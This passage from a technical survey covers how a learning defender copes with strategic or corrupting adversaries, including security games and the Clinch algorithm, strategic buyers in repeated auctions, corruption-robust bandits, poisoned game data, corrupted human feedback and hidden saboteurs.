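The simplest way to add a delay is to run *D* separate copies of a learning algorithm in turn. With *D* = 70, the first copy plays rounds 1, 71, 141 and so on, and learns only from those rounds. This works with any algorithm, but each copy learns from scratch, so the total regret can be up to *D* times that of a single copy. Haghtalab and colleagues use this approach for classifiers such as spam filters, where senders adapt their messages to the filter. An existing algorithm for that problem has regret of order $T^{3/4}$ over *T* rounds. Seventy copies that share the rounds have regret of order $70\,(T/70)^{3/4}$, nearly three times as much.

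A batching defender plans a block of rounds in advance and looks at the attacks only when the block ends. Batched algorithms are often easier to design, but batching alone doesn't guarantee a delay, because an attack in the last round of one block can affect the first round of the next. Two copies of the algorithm can guarantee one by playing alternate blocks, so that what one copy observes doesn't affect play until the other has finished its block. This at most doubles the regret.

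A defender searching for a good commitment can use the waiting time better. It tries one new commitment in the first round of each block, then plays the best one it has found so far and ignores the attacks until the block ends. The attacker has no reason to lie in the ignored rounds, and the defender doesn't have to repeat a poor commitment 70 times.

### Clinch

Earlier query methods map boundaries near which the attacker loses almost nothing by lying, so even a small tolerance for dishonesty causes problems. The Clinch algorithm avoids mapping these boundaries.

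It looks for a conservative commitment, which covers a target only if the attacker is willing to attack it. In the earlier game with one guard and three targets, the attacker gains 3 at A and 2 at B or C. Coverage of (1/3, 0, 0) is conservative, because the attacker then gets 2 at every target and so is willing to attack A. Coverage of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) isn't, because the attacker strictly prefers A and the coverage of B and C is wasted.

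The attacker's expected payoff, *w*, fully determines a conservative commitment. A target that would pay more than *w* if unguarded must have just enough coverage to bring it down to *w*, and the others must have none. For *w* up to 2, the conservative commitments in the example are

$$\left(1-\tfrac{w}{3},\;1-\tfrac{w}{2},\;1-\tfrac{w}{2}\right).$$

Lowering *w* increases the coverage of every target that is already covered, and never removes a target from those the attacker is willing to attack. The defender therefore does best by making *w* as low as its guards allow. One guard can lower *w* to 3/2, which gives the familiar optimum of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). So the defender can find its best commitment by minimising the attacker's payoff, even though their interests aren't opposite. This is much easier than maximising its own payoff directly, because the attacker's payoff changes gradually with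 coverage, while the defender's payoff jumps whenever the attacker switches targets.

Each attack also gives the defender a lower bound on the coverage it is looking for. If an honest attacker chooses a target, its payoff there is at least the minimum *w*, so the best commitment must cover that target at least as heavily as the current one does. Clinch uses this as follows:

1. Keep a lower and an upper bound on the best coverage of each target. The commitments within these bounds are the remaining candidates.
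2. Try the centroid of the candidates, their centre of gravity.
3. Raise the attacked target's lower bound to its current coverage, minus a small allowance for dishonesty. The allowance is *C*ε, where *C* limits how quickly the attacker's payoff changes with coverage and how slowly.
4. When a target's coverage has almost no room left to rise, fix it. Repeat from step 2 until the attacker chooses a target whose coverage is already fixed.
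5. Trim the result. For each target in turn, use a halving search to reduce its coverage until the attacker is just willing to attack it, but don't go below its lower bound.

The centroid guarantees steady progress because any flat cut through the centroid of a convex region leaves at least 1/*e* of its volume, about 37%, on each side (Grünbaum, 1960). Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, even with the allowance for dishonesty, each attack removes at least a tenth of the candidates, except when the algorithm fixes a target. The trimming is necessary because the first four steps only make the attacker's payoff low, and may leave coverage on targets that the attacker wouldn't attack anyway.

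Finally, the defender covers the target it would prefer the attacker to choose a little less, so that even a slightly dishonest attacker chooses it. In the two-target game with a tolerance of 0.03, the defender would cover A just under 74.25% of the time, and its expected payoff would be about −0.258 instead of −0.25.

For a defender with a single guard, Haghtalab and colleagues give a simpler version. It starts with lower bounds of zero and divides the unassigned part of the guard's time equally among all the targets. The attacked target keeps its share, and the defender divides what remains again. Here are the first five queries in the three-target game, with an honest attacker:

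| Query | Coverage of A, B, C | Attack | Lower bounds afterwards | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | A | 0.33, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.22, 0.22 | B | 0.33, 0.22, 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.48, 0.37, 0.15 | C | 0.33, 0.22, 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.25 | A | 0.43, 0.22, 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.21 | C | 0.43, 0.22, 0.21 | 0.13 |

Each query assigns a third of the remaining time (1/*n* with *n* targets). After twelve queries, less than 1% is unassigned, and the bounds are close to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

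### How many queries Clinch needs

Clinch needs on the order of *n* log(*Cn*/δ) queries to find every target's best coverage to within δ. With payoffs of *L* bits, that is about *nL* for a close approximation and $n^2L$ for the exact optimum, compared with $n^3L$ for Peng and colleagues' method. There isn't much room for improvement, because each answer is one of *n* targets and so carries at most log₂ *n* bits, while describing the best commitment takes about *n* log₂(1/δ) bits.

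Clinch is faster than earlier methods for two reasons. Those methods tested whether a commitment lay in one particular target's region, so they made little use of an answer that named a different target. They also searched each region separately, but one search is enough because the best conservative commitment belongs to every non-empty region.

The journal version (*Operations Research*, 2026) includes simulations with honest attackers. Haghtalab and colleagues compared Clinch with the older method of Peng and colleagues, running each until the coverage was accurate to eight decimal places. In random games, Clinch needed fewer than 100 queries for 5 targets and fewer than 2,000 for 100 targets, while the older method needed over 4,000 and over 2 million. In a second set of games, where all targets were equal, the older method had severe numerical problems, and the researchers had to perturb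 the payoffs slightly to make it work. It still needed over 100 million queries for 100 targets.

### Regret with known and unknown patience

A defender who knows γ can run Clinch in epochs and halve its error target each time. After each query, it plays its best commitment so far for about *H* rounds, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. There are about *n* log *T* queries over the whole game, and each costs at most 1. The waiting rounds cost roughly *nH* in the first epoch, but half as much in the next and half again in the one after, so their total stays near *nH*. The regret against the best commitment is therefore of order

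$$n\,(\log T+H),$$

ignoring further logarithms.

If the defender doesn't know γ, it can run about log₂ *T* copies of Clinch with different delays. The first copy plays every second round, the next every fourth, the next every eighth, and so on. A copy with too short a delay may have received false answers, but the bounds of every copy with a long enough delay contain the best commitment. The defender doesn't know which delays are long enough, so it starts with the slowest copy and adds faster ones for as long as some commitment satisfies all of their bounds. It then plays a commitment that satisfies them all. Every copy with a long enough delay gets included, because the best commitment satisfies all of their bounds, so the defender's choice always lies within the bounds of the fastest of these copies. Including a copy that received false answers can only narrow the choice further.

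Not knowing γ multiplies the regret by roughly log *T*. Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this increase.

The simulations with discounting attackers used random games with 3 targets over 500 rounds and 10 targets over 1,000 rounds. Regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds when the blocks were too short for the attacker's patience. It always grew more slowly than that with several copies, but in some games using several copies did noticeably worse than using the best single block length. The simulated attackers assumed that they would respond honestly in all later rounds, so they would have missed any strategy that benefits them only after a series of lies. The theorem rules out harmful strategies of that kind when the delay is long enough, but the simulations may understate the harm when the delay is too short.

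Haghtalab and colleagues also tried hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a payoff τ rounds away by 1/(1 + *k*τ). This factor falls so slowly that its sum over all future rounds is infinite, and the formula for the delay no longer applies. The best block length depended heavily on how long the game lasted. Running several copies sometimes beat every block length they tried, perhaps because the defender never kept to one commitment for long and a single lie could influence fewer rounds.

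### Pricing against a strategic buyer

The idea of relying on an opponent's impatience comes from research on auctions. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller (the defender) who offers the same buyer (the attacker) an item at a posted price in every round. This setting is common in online advertising, where many auctions have only one bidder, who may want thousands of slots a day.

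An ordinary no-regret seller is easy to mislead. A buyer who rejects every price above a few cents teaches it to charge a few cents, and a seller with lower regret learns this faster. Given those rejections, a few cents was the best fixed price in hindsight, so the no-regret guarantee holds but is useless. Amin and colleagues instead measure regret against what the seller would have earned by offering the best fixed price to an honest buyer.

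Their first algorithm starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by a factor β, slightly below 1, after each rejection. The buyer has to decide how long to hold out. If its value for the item is *v* in every round, it does best to start buying once the price is at most

$$\frac{v}{1+(1-\beta)\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)}.$$

Over 10,000 rounds, the recommended β is 100/101, so each price cut is about 1%. A buyer with γ = 0.9 then holds out until the price falls to 92% of the buyer's value. A buyer with γ = 0.99 waits for the price to fall to 50% of that value, and one with γ = 0.999 waits for 9%. The regret is at most of order *H*√*T*.

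Amin and colleagues' second algorithm is for buyers whose value varies from round to round. It alternates between testing a list of prices and charging whichever price did best in the latest tests. Longer tests give better estimates and make lying more expensive, because the buyer must give up more good purchases to influence the result. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), a survey, explains a similar argument for random prices. A lie costs the buyer the difference between the price and the buyer's value. If the price is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, it falls within ε of that value with probability at most 2ε, so the buyer can rarely lie at little cost.

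Later work on pricing sharpened these bounds. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proves that no algorithm in a broad family that only lowers its price can achieve regret better than order √*T*, and gives a different algorithm that comes much closer to the optimum. According to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019), the slowest possible growth in regret is log log *T* when the buyer's value and γ are both fixed. For such a buyer, Haghtalab and colleagues' batched halving search has regret of order log *T* + *H* log *H*, a better bound than those of earlier methods when the buyer is fairly patient.

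### Why a perfectly patient buyer cannot lose

All of these guarantees fail against a buyer who doesn't discount at all. Amin and colleagues prove that such a buyer can force regret of at least *T*/12 on any seller.

Suppose the buyer's value is the same in every round, and the seller has announced its algorithm. For each possible value *b*, a buyer with that value has a best plan, which determines how often it buys and how much it pays on average. We can therefore treat the algorithm as a menu with one entry for each value. A buyer with value *v* can get the entry for any *b* by behaving as though its value were *b*, so its own entry must be at least as good for it as any other. It can also reject every price, so its own entry must be worth at least zero to it.

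A seller who meets the buyer only once and offers it a menu faces the same constraints. No menu can collect nearly the full value from every possible buyer. For example, a fixed price of 1/2 earns nothing from a buyer who values the item at 0.49, and only half of what it is worth to a buyer who values it at 1. Amin and colleagues show that every menu has some value *v* at which the seller's expected revenue is at least 1/12 below *v*. In the repeated game, the seller loses that much per round on average, however long it learns.

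The seller can still get a good estimate of the buyer's value quickly if it draws its prices at random and never adjusts them, because the buyer then has no reason to lie. But if the seller planned to use that estimate, the buyer would respond differently.

The menu is a policy of the kind described in the previous section. A learning algorithm can do no better than a well-chosen policy against an attacker with unlimited patience. How much the defender loses as a result depends on the possible types, as in the two-target game.

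### Exploring first and then committing

A defender who explores for a while and then settles on one strategy is especially exposed to a patient attacker. Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games*, study this approach, called explore-then-commit, in a game where the defender designs incentives for a better-informed attacker. Against a myopic attacker, the defender can overcome its lack of information through repeated play. Güçlü and colleagues use the same game and report that the defender's regret is of order √*T* against a myopic attacker but may grow in proportion to *T* against a patient one, who may find it worthwhile to force that outcome.

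In this game, the defender and the attacker share work. They contribute *u* and *v* respectively, and both want the total to match ζ, which only the attacker knows. In one version, the defender's cost is $(\zeta-u-v)^2+2u^2+1.5v^2$ and the attacker's is $(\zeta-u-v)^2+v^2$. The defender announces how its contribution will depend on the attacker's contribution and on its own estimate of ζ. If ζ is 1 and the estimate is correct, the attacker contributes about 0.31, and the costs are 0.46 for the defender and 0.31 for the attacker. If the defender instead thinks ζ is 3, it contributes 1 and the attacker contributes nothing, which raises the defender's cost to 2 and lowers the attacker's to 0.

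Suppose the defender estimates ζ over the first 100 of 10,000 rounds and then stops learning. The attacker can raise the estimate from 1 to 3 by contributing about 0.92 more than its myopic best response during exploration. The attacker loses about 123 in total by doing this but saves over 3,000 in the remaining rounds. The defender loses over four times what it should in each of those rounds, so its regret grows in proportion to the length of the game. A longer exploration phase would increase the attacker's loss from misleading the defender but would also use up more of the game.

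### Patient attackers

The delay that keeps an attacker nearly honest grows slightly faster than *H*. With ε = 0.01, it comes to:

| Discount factor | *H* | Delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 922 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,513 |

A full search needs many such delays. With ten targets, the single-guard version of Clinch needs 60 queries to find every coverage to within 0.01. Even in the most favourable case, where *C* = 1, ε has to be 0.0005, which requires a delay of 100 rounds when γ = 0.9. The search then takes about 6,000 rounds, or 16 years if the patrols change daily. With γ = 0.99 it takes 200 years. The defender uses its best estimate in the meantime, so these years aren't all wasted, but it would reach the final precision too late for it to be useful.

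Ordinary financial discounting makes an attacker far too patient for this method. An attacker who discounts by 10% a year and faces a new patrol each day has an *H* of about 3,500, and a single delay at ε = 0.01 would last around 120 years. The method needs an attacker with a stronger reason to hurry. Amin and colleagues give the example of advertisers, who value showing an advert to somebody who has just looked at a product much more than showing it later. A smuggler who expects to quit soon is also impatient, but an organisation that will send other smugglers afterwards has reason to care what the guards learn from each of them.

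### Attackers who change or make mistakes

Slow learning hurts the defender if the attacker's preferences really change. Suppose the defender in the two-target game has settled on covering A 74% of the time, and then the value of A to the attacker falls from 3 to 1. The attacker moves to B, and the defender expects −0.74 a round when it could get −0.50. After a delay of 70 rounds, the defender would be about 17 units worse off before it could begin to respond. Clinch would not respond at all, because it assumes that the game is the same in every round. It never lowers a lower bound within a search, and it stops learning once its last search is over. The defender could restart it from time to time, but a search that takes years would not help against poachers who change their habits every season.

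The delay argument allows the attacker's payoffs to vary. In the spam-filter application, the senders and their costs can differ in every round. But the guarantee there compares the defender with the best single filter for the whole period, so it doesn't ensure that the defender will keep up with changes.

Clinch is also fragile if the attacker makes larger mistakes than it allows for. In the second query of the three-target example, A is only 0.22 worse for the attacker than its best choice. If the attacker chose A by mistake, the algorithm would raise A's lower bound to 0.56, above the correct coverage of 0.50. It would then divide the remaining time between B and C, leaving each with 0.22. The attacker would attack one of those, and the defender would expect −0.78 a round instead of −0.50. An attacker who doesn't know about the delay, or doesn't believe in it, could cause the same damage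 with a lie that doesn't benefit it.

The method is much slower outside security games. Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm for general Stackelberg games starts by trying random commitments, and keeps one only if small changes to it don't change the attacker's response. The number of trials needed to find a suitable starting point is roughly proportional to 1/*V*, where *V* is the chance that a random commitment falls well inside the region that contains the best one. That chance can be tiny when the defender has many actions, and the defender has to wait out the delay in every trial.

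## Treat manipulation as a limited amount of corruption

A defender can also ignore the attacker's motives and patience, and assume only that the attacker can falsify a limited amount of what the defender observes. This limit is the manipulation budget, *C*. The defender then looks for a learning rule whose losses grow slowly with *C*, whether the cause of the false observations is malicious or innocent. For example, a restaurant's ratings may fall because a competitor posts fake reviews or because of building work next door. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) treats both as corruption.

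Suppose a ranger service has tried a patrol route ten times and scored each patrol between 0 and 1. The scores are 0.56, 0.57, 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.64, which average 0.60. Another route averages 0.55. If somebody changes the 0.64 to 0, the first route's average drops to 0.536 and the service switches to the worse route. A trimmed mean, which here discards the highest score and the lowest score before averaging, falls only to 0.591, so the service would keep the better route. But if somebody changes the two best scores to 0, the trimmed mean falls to 0.514. The service therefore needs some idea of how many scores are false to decide how many to discard.

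Trimming doesn't help when each patrol's reward is 1 for finding a snare and 0 otherwise, because a false 0 looks the same as a true one. Collecting more data helps because alterations that add up to *C* can move an average of *n* rewards by at most *C*/*n*. Most of the methods below rely on this bound.

### How cheaply an attacker can mislead a standard learner

UCB (upper confidence bound), a popular rule for the bandit problem, picks the action with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for rarely tried actions. The attack by Jun and colleagues steers a learner to an inferior action by lowering the rewards of the others. It works against UCB even if the attacker doesn't know any of the true averages. Whenever the learner picks another action, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that action's average a fixed margin below a cautious estimate of the inferior action's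 average.

Their theorem applies, for example, to two actions whose average rewards differ by 0.2, with random noise of about 0.1 in each reward and an attacker who uses a margin of 0.1. In a million rounds, the defender picks the better action at most 126 times, and with 95% probability the attacker alters rewards by no more than about 62 in total. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) describes an attack whose total alteration over *T* rounds grows only about as fast as the square root of log *T*, and proves that this is close to the smallest possible.

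Standard learners are this fragile because they rely on a few early observations. Another common method tries all the actions in turn and permanently drops any action whose confidence interval lies entirely below another's. With clean data, this takes a number of rounds proportional to log *T*. Lykouris and colleagues point out that an attacker who corrupts those rounds can make the defender drop the best action.

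### Learning rules that tolerate corruption

Lykouris and colleagues define the budget as the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the attacker makes to any action's reward:

$$C=\sum_{t}\max_a\,\bigl|\tilde r_t(a)-r_t(a)\bigr|,$$

where $r_t(a)$ is the true reward and $\tilde r_t(a)$ the altered one. The attacker knows how likely the defender is to choose each action, but has to make its changes before the defender chooses.

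If the defender knows *C*, it can widen its confidence intervals to allow for the corruption. If it doesn't, it can run several copies of the elimination method and pick one at random each round, using some copies much less often than others. A copy that the defender uses in 1% of rounds meets only about 1% of the corruption, so a total of 100 leaves it with about 1. The rarely used copies learn slowly but are hard to fool, and when one of them eliminates an action, the faster copies have to drop it too. With *K* actions, where action *a* earns $\Delta_a$ less than the best on average, the regret is at most of order

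$$K\,C\sum_a\frac{1}{\Delta_a},$$

ignoring logarithms and taking *C* to be at least 1.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replace the multiplication with an addition:

$$K\,C+\sum_a\frac{1}{\Delta_a}.$$

With ten actions, gaps of 0.1 and a budget of 100, the first expression is 90,000 and the second is 1,090. The second, additive form has since become the standard benchmark, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026).

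Gupta and colleagues' algorithm never eliminates an action. It runs in epochs of increasing length, and in each epoch it tries every action a number of times proportional to $1/\hat\Delta^2$, where $\hat\Delta$ is the action's estimated gap from the previous epoch. An action that looks bad still gets a few tries in every epoch, so it can recover if corruption made it look bad. Each epoch uses only the estimates from the one before, so the effect of old corruption fades.

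Choosing actions at random also protects the defender. Suppose the defender tries an action in 1% of the rounds of a 10,000-round epoch, which gives 100 tries, and the attacker uses a budget of 100 on that action. Because the attacker doesn't know which rounds those will be, only about 1 unit of the budget falls on those tries, and the action's average moves by about 0.01.

The constants in the proof are large. For ten actions, a million rounds and 95% confidence, the algorithm as written chooses actions uniformly at random for its first 106,000 rounds. A practical version would presumably use a much smaller constant, but the theorem would no longer apply to it.

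Lykouris and colleagues prove that a learner that does well on clean data cannot avoid losing an amount proportional to *C*. To see why, suppose two actions have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the attacker shifts every reward by 0.1 so that the averages appear swapped. The record is then the same as in an honest game where the second action is better. A learner that learns quickly in the honest game will choose the second action here and lose 0.1 a round, exactly the amount by which the attacker shifts each reward.

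### When the attacker sees the choice first

The previous guarantees fail if the attacker can alter the reward after seeing the defender's choice. In the 10,000-round example, the attacker could use its whole budget on the 100 actual tries and move the average by 1 instead of 0.01. Jun and colleagues' attacker has this advantage.

Researchers have mostly studied this stronger attacker in linear bandits, where *d* known features describe each action and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* gives an algorithm with regret of order

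$$\sqrt{d\,T\log K}+d\,C,$$

ignoring further logarithms. The first term matches the best known rate without corruption, and no algorithm can improve on the second by more than a logarithmic factor. The rewards may even change from round to round in response to the defender's past choices.

The defender must know *C* or an upper limit on it. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, the attacker swaps the defender's action instead of changing its reward. The defence in that paper also needs an upper limit, *A*, on the total amount of manipulation, and its regret is of order max{log *T*, *A*}.

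*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) explains why this requirement is hard to remove. If a defender who doesn't know *C* has regret of at most *R* on every clean problem, an attacker who sees its choices can force regret proportional to *T* with a budget of order *R*/*d*. For a defender with clean regret of about *d*√*T*, that budget is about √*T*. Over a million rounds, this is 1,000 units, or an average of a thousandth of a unit per round. Overestimating *C* is safe but can raise the regret bound even if nobody interferes.

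### Poisoned records of a game

Corruption can also mislead a defender who learns a whole game from old records. In a Markov game, the players' actions determine their rewards and the state in which they play the next round. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) considers two players with opposite interests who learn such a game from a fixed dataset. An attacker who changes the recorded rewards can, under mild conditions, make both players adopt almost any pair of strategies it chooses as their Nash equilibrium.

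A one-round game with two gates shows how this works. The defender earns 1 for guarding the gate that the attacker chooses and 0 otherwise, so it should toss a coin. The attacker changes two of the recorded rewards:

| | Attack left | Attack right |
|---|---|---|
| Guard left | 1, recorded as 0.5 | 0, recorded as 0.6 |
| Guard right | 0 | 1 |

In the altered record, guarding left is the defender's best response to an attack on the left, and attacking left is the attacker's best response to a guard on the left. This pair of moves is the only equilibrium of the recorded game, so the defender always guards left. The attacker then attacks on the right and wins every time.

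The attacker must make the false equilibrium unique, because otherwise the defender might settle on a different one. The paper works out when an equilibrium is unique and looks for the smallest changes that make the false one unique. Setting every reward for the desired behaviour to the maximum might also work, but would require larger changes than necessary.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies the defender's side of a similar problem. The dataset contains people's judgements about which of two sequences of play is better for each player. An attacker can inspect the dataset and change a fraction ε of it in any way. The defender fits the rewards with trimmed maximum likelihood, which applies the idea of the trimmed mean to a statistical model. It then looks for strategies with a small Nash gap, which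 is the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy alone.

If the clean data cover every relevant direction of play, the gap grows roughly in proportion to ε. If they cover only an equilibrium and one player's departures from it, the gap grows like √ε. With 1% of the data corrupted, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1. If the attacker controls the same fraction of a larger dataset, the extra data reduce the error from random noise but not the error from corruption. Both methods are also impractical to compute. Nika and colleagues' more practical algorithm keeps the √ε rate but finds only a weaker kind of equilibrium.

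### Corrupted judgements

Human judgements also arrive one at a time, while the learner is acting on them. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let an attacker see each judgement and reverse up to *C* of them over *K* episodes. The defender wants to do well in its worst outcomes, and so maximises the average over the worst share α of them. When it knows how its actions affect the state, the main terms in its regret are

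$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha},$$

where κ reflects how strongly judgements respond to differences in reward. If only the worst 5% of outcomes count, the first term is about 4.5 times as large as it would be for a defender who cares about the overall average, and the corruption term is 20 times as large. An error about those outcomes can count for up to 20 times as much, which makes them an attractive target.

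The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve features it has little data on, since a false judgement would do the most damage there. It sets the weight before it receives the judgement, so the attacker can't influence the weight by reversing that judgement. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the algorithm consistently had lower regret than the same method without weights.

A defender who knows who gave each judgement can also try to work out whom to trust. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) estimates a trust score for each person along with the rewards. The learner reverses the answers of anyone with a negative score, so consistent liars become useful. However, the data fit equally well if every reward and every trust score changes sign, which would make the learner pursue the opposite of what it should. The method therefore needs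 a majority of reliable people. In simulations with such a majority, it picked the right sign about 99% of the time. The simulated liars were not strategic, though, and a person who expected the reversal could earn a negative score and then start telling the truth, so that the learner would reverse true answers.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) prove in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* that if most judges are biased in the same direction, a learner with low regret by their standard has regret proportional to *T* by the true one. They propose occasionally checking the judges against facts the learner can verify for itself, and reducing each judge's weight according to the size of its error. If there are four biased judges for every honest one, and each check cuts their relative weight by about 10%, the biased judges have less than 1% of the influence after 60 checks.

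Ghasemi and Crowley argue that a strategic judge would have to keep its bias small to retain any influence. They assume in their proof that the checks measure the true reward without bias. If the learner can check only certain kinds of question, a judge who knows which ones could answer those honestly and lie about the rest.

### Hidden saboteurs

A defender can be unsafe even when the total corruption during learning is low. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team in which some unknown members can replace their assigned actions after hearing the plan. The defender sees the plan, the rewards and the state, but not what the members actually did.

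The main example has one round per episode and two team members, whom we can picture as guards in a building with two doors. Guard 2 is a saboteur with a key to one door, and the defender doesn't know which one. A thief gets in only if guard 2 unlocks that door while guard 1 is at the other. The defender earns 1 on nights without a theft and 0 otherwise.

Suppose guard 2 never unlocks the door while the defender is learning. The defender earns 1 every night wherever it places guard 1, so it never finds out which door is at risk. Its regret, measured by what it earned, is zero. Sun and Wang also define security regret, which compares what a strategy would earn in the worst case with the most any strategy could guarantee. For at least one of the two possible doors, the defender's expected security regret is at least *K*/2 after *K* nights, whatever its learning rule. This is true even if the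 defender knows that guard 2 is the saboteur.

If the plan was for guard 2 to leave the door locked, the saboteur did exactly as planned, so the total corruption was zero. Sun and Wang argue more generally that a guarantee based on a corruption budget doesn't certify the worst case when saboteurs can act at any time.

They also give an algorithm whose expected security regret grows like √*K*, plus a term for how far the saboteurs' behaviour fell short of the worst they could have done. That term is zero if the saboteurs always do their worst, so saboteurs who hold back leave the defender more exposed than ones who attack from the start. The algorithm relies on a planning step for which they offer no efficient method.

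### When manipulation costs the attacker reward

The bandit models ignore what manipulation costs the attacker. In Güçlü and colleagues' model, the attacker has a manipulation budget, can manipulate only through its own moves, and bears the cost of those moves. They use the shared-work game from the previous section, with the same costs. The defender contributes *u*, the attacker contributes *v*, and only the attacker knows the right total, ζ.

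The defender has an estimate *z* of ζ and announces that it will contribute *u* = (*z* − *v*)/3. If the estimate is right, the attacker's best response gives the defender the lowest cost it could have achieved by controlling both contributions. Substituting the rule into the attacker's cost, $(\zeta-u-v)^2+v^2$, gives

$$\Bigl(\zeta-\tfrac{z}{3}-\tfrac{2v}{3}\Bigr)^2+v^2,$$

which is smallest at *v* = (6ζ − 2*z*)/13. If the attacker contributes *m* more than this, its cost in the round is

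$$\tfrac{13}{9}\,m^2+\tfrac{1}{13}\,(z-3\zeta)^2.$$

The first term is the price of manipulation, and the second falls as the estimate approaches 3ζ. (The defender sees *v* with some random noise, which adds a constant that neither side can change.)

The budget *C* limits the expected total of the first term over *T* rounds, so it adds up squared deviations, whereas the budgets in the bandit models add up the deviations themselves. Up to constant factors, the defender's regret is the total of its squared estimation errors and the attacker's squared deviations.

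No method of estimation can keep the worst-case regret below the order of *C*, for *C* up to *T*. An example with two attackers, one with ζ = 1 and one with ζ = 1.1, shows why. Suppose the defender estimates both accurately and neither manipulates much. The first attacker could imitate the second by contributing an extra 0.046 in each round. The defender would then see exactly what it would have seen from the second attacker, and estimate ζ at about 1.1. By imitating, the first attacker would lose 0.003 a round and gain 0.03, so staying honest was not its best plan.

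When two types are a distance δ apart, an attacker that imitates the other type loses an amount proportional to δ² and gains an amount proportional to δ, so imitating a close enough type is always worthwhile. The budget allows a δ of order √(*C*/*T*), so against at least one of the two types the defender must suffer errors or manipulation of about that size. Squaring this and adding it up over *T* rounds gives a regret of order *C*. The attacker doesn't have to be perfectly rational, because the gain is large enough to outweigh some careless planning.

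Even against an honest attacker, random noise leaves a squared error of about 1/*t* after *t* observations, which adds up to about log *T* over *T* rounds. Together with the previous argument, this gives the lower bound mentioned earlier, of order max{log *T*, min{*C*, *T*}}.

A simple average achieves this rate. After each round, the defender calculates which ζ would explain the attacker's contribution if the attacker were honest. Here that value is (13*v* + 2*z*)/6. The defender averages these values over all past rounds and clips the average to the range of possible types. The proof uses Hardy's inequality: for any sequence, the squares of the running averages sum to at most four times the sum of the squared terms. Manipulation totaling *C* therefore adds at most a constant multiple of *C* to the total squared error, and the defender doesn't need to know *C* to compute the average.

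A plain average works here, even though one false score ruined it in the ranger example, because the budget counts the square of each deviation. To move an average of 100 contributions by 0.1, the attacker can stray by 0.1 every time, and the squares add up to 1 before multiplying by 13/9. If it strays by 10 once instead, the total is 100. Extreme values use up so much of the budget that the defender doesn't need to trim them.

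Averaging over the whole game is also much safer than exploring for a while and then committing. In the previous section's example, the defender lost about 15,000 over 9,900 rounds because the attacker had manipulated the 100 rounds of exploration before them. If the defender keeps averaging and the attacker returns to honest play after round 100, the false contributions become a shrinking share of the record, and the defender loses only about 150 over the same 9,900 rounds.

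A little manipulation can even help the defender. Güçlü and colleagues give an example with a crude learning rule that uses only the latest contribution and whose average estimate of ζ is 0.46 times the true value. The attacker wants an estimate of 3ζ, so it pushes the estimate up, which at first brings it closer to the truth. With a budget of 0.0003 per round, the average estimate for ζ = 1 rises from 0.462 to 0.476 and the defender's regret falls, but with a budget of 0.01, the regret is higher than with no manipulation.

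The benefit is tiny, however. By their formula, manipulation lowers the regret per round by at most 0.0004, from about 0.146. Against an honest attacker, replacing the crude rule with the average would remove nearly all of that regret.

### Attackers who distort every round

All of these guarantees become useless if the attacker can distort every round, because *C* then grows in proportion to *T*. Suppose an attacker changes every reward by 0.05 in a bandit problem with *K* = 20 actions. Over *T* rounds, *C* is 0.05*T*, so the corruption term *KC* in Gupta and colleagues' regret bound equals *T*. With rewards between 0 and 1, even a defender who ignores the data has regret of at most *T*.

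A defender can still learn something useful when its guarantee is empty. In Güçlü and colleagues' game with ζ = 1, an attacker who deviates by the same amount in every round does best with a deviation of about 0.18, which raises the averaging defender's estimate to 1.4. This uses about 0.05 of budget per round, and the defender loses about 0.09 a round for as long as the game lasts. If the defender always assumed that ζ was 0, it would lose about 0.38 a round against an honest attacker. Both losses grow in proportion to *T*, so a bound that gives only the order of growth doesn't distinguish between them.

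It is harder to say where the defender gets its value of *C*. Suppose it believes that the attacker in the two-target game can give at most five false answers in total. It can repeat each query until one target has drawn six attacks, because five false answers cannot produce six attacks on the wrong target. If the belief is correct, a search with ten queries takes at most 65 rounds and gives the correct result.

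But an attacker who wants to seem indifferent between the targets needs at most 60 false answers to get through the same search. If it can give that many, the defender settles on coverage of (1/2, 1/2) and keeps losing an extra 1/4 a round, even though the attacker no longer has to lie. If the attacker's patience is limited, the defender can justify assuming some limit on the number of lies that lower the attacker's payoff. Otherwise, the defender needs another reason to assume a limit of five rather than 60, and it can't get that reason from observing the attacks.

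## Train the defender against learned adversaries

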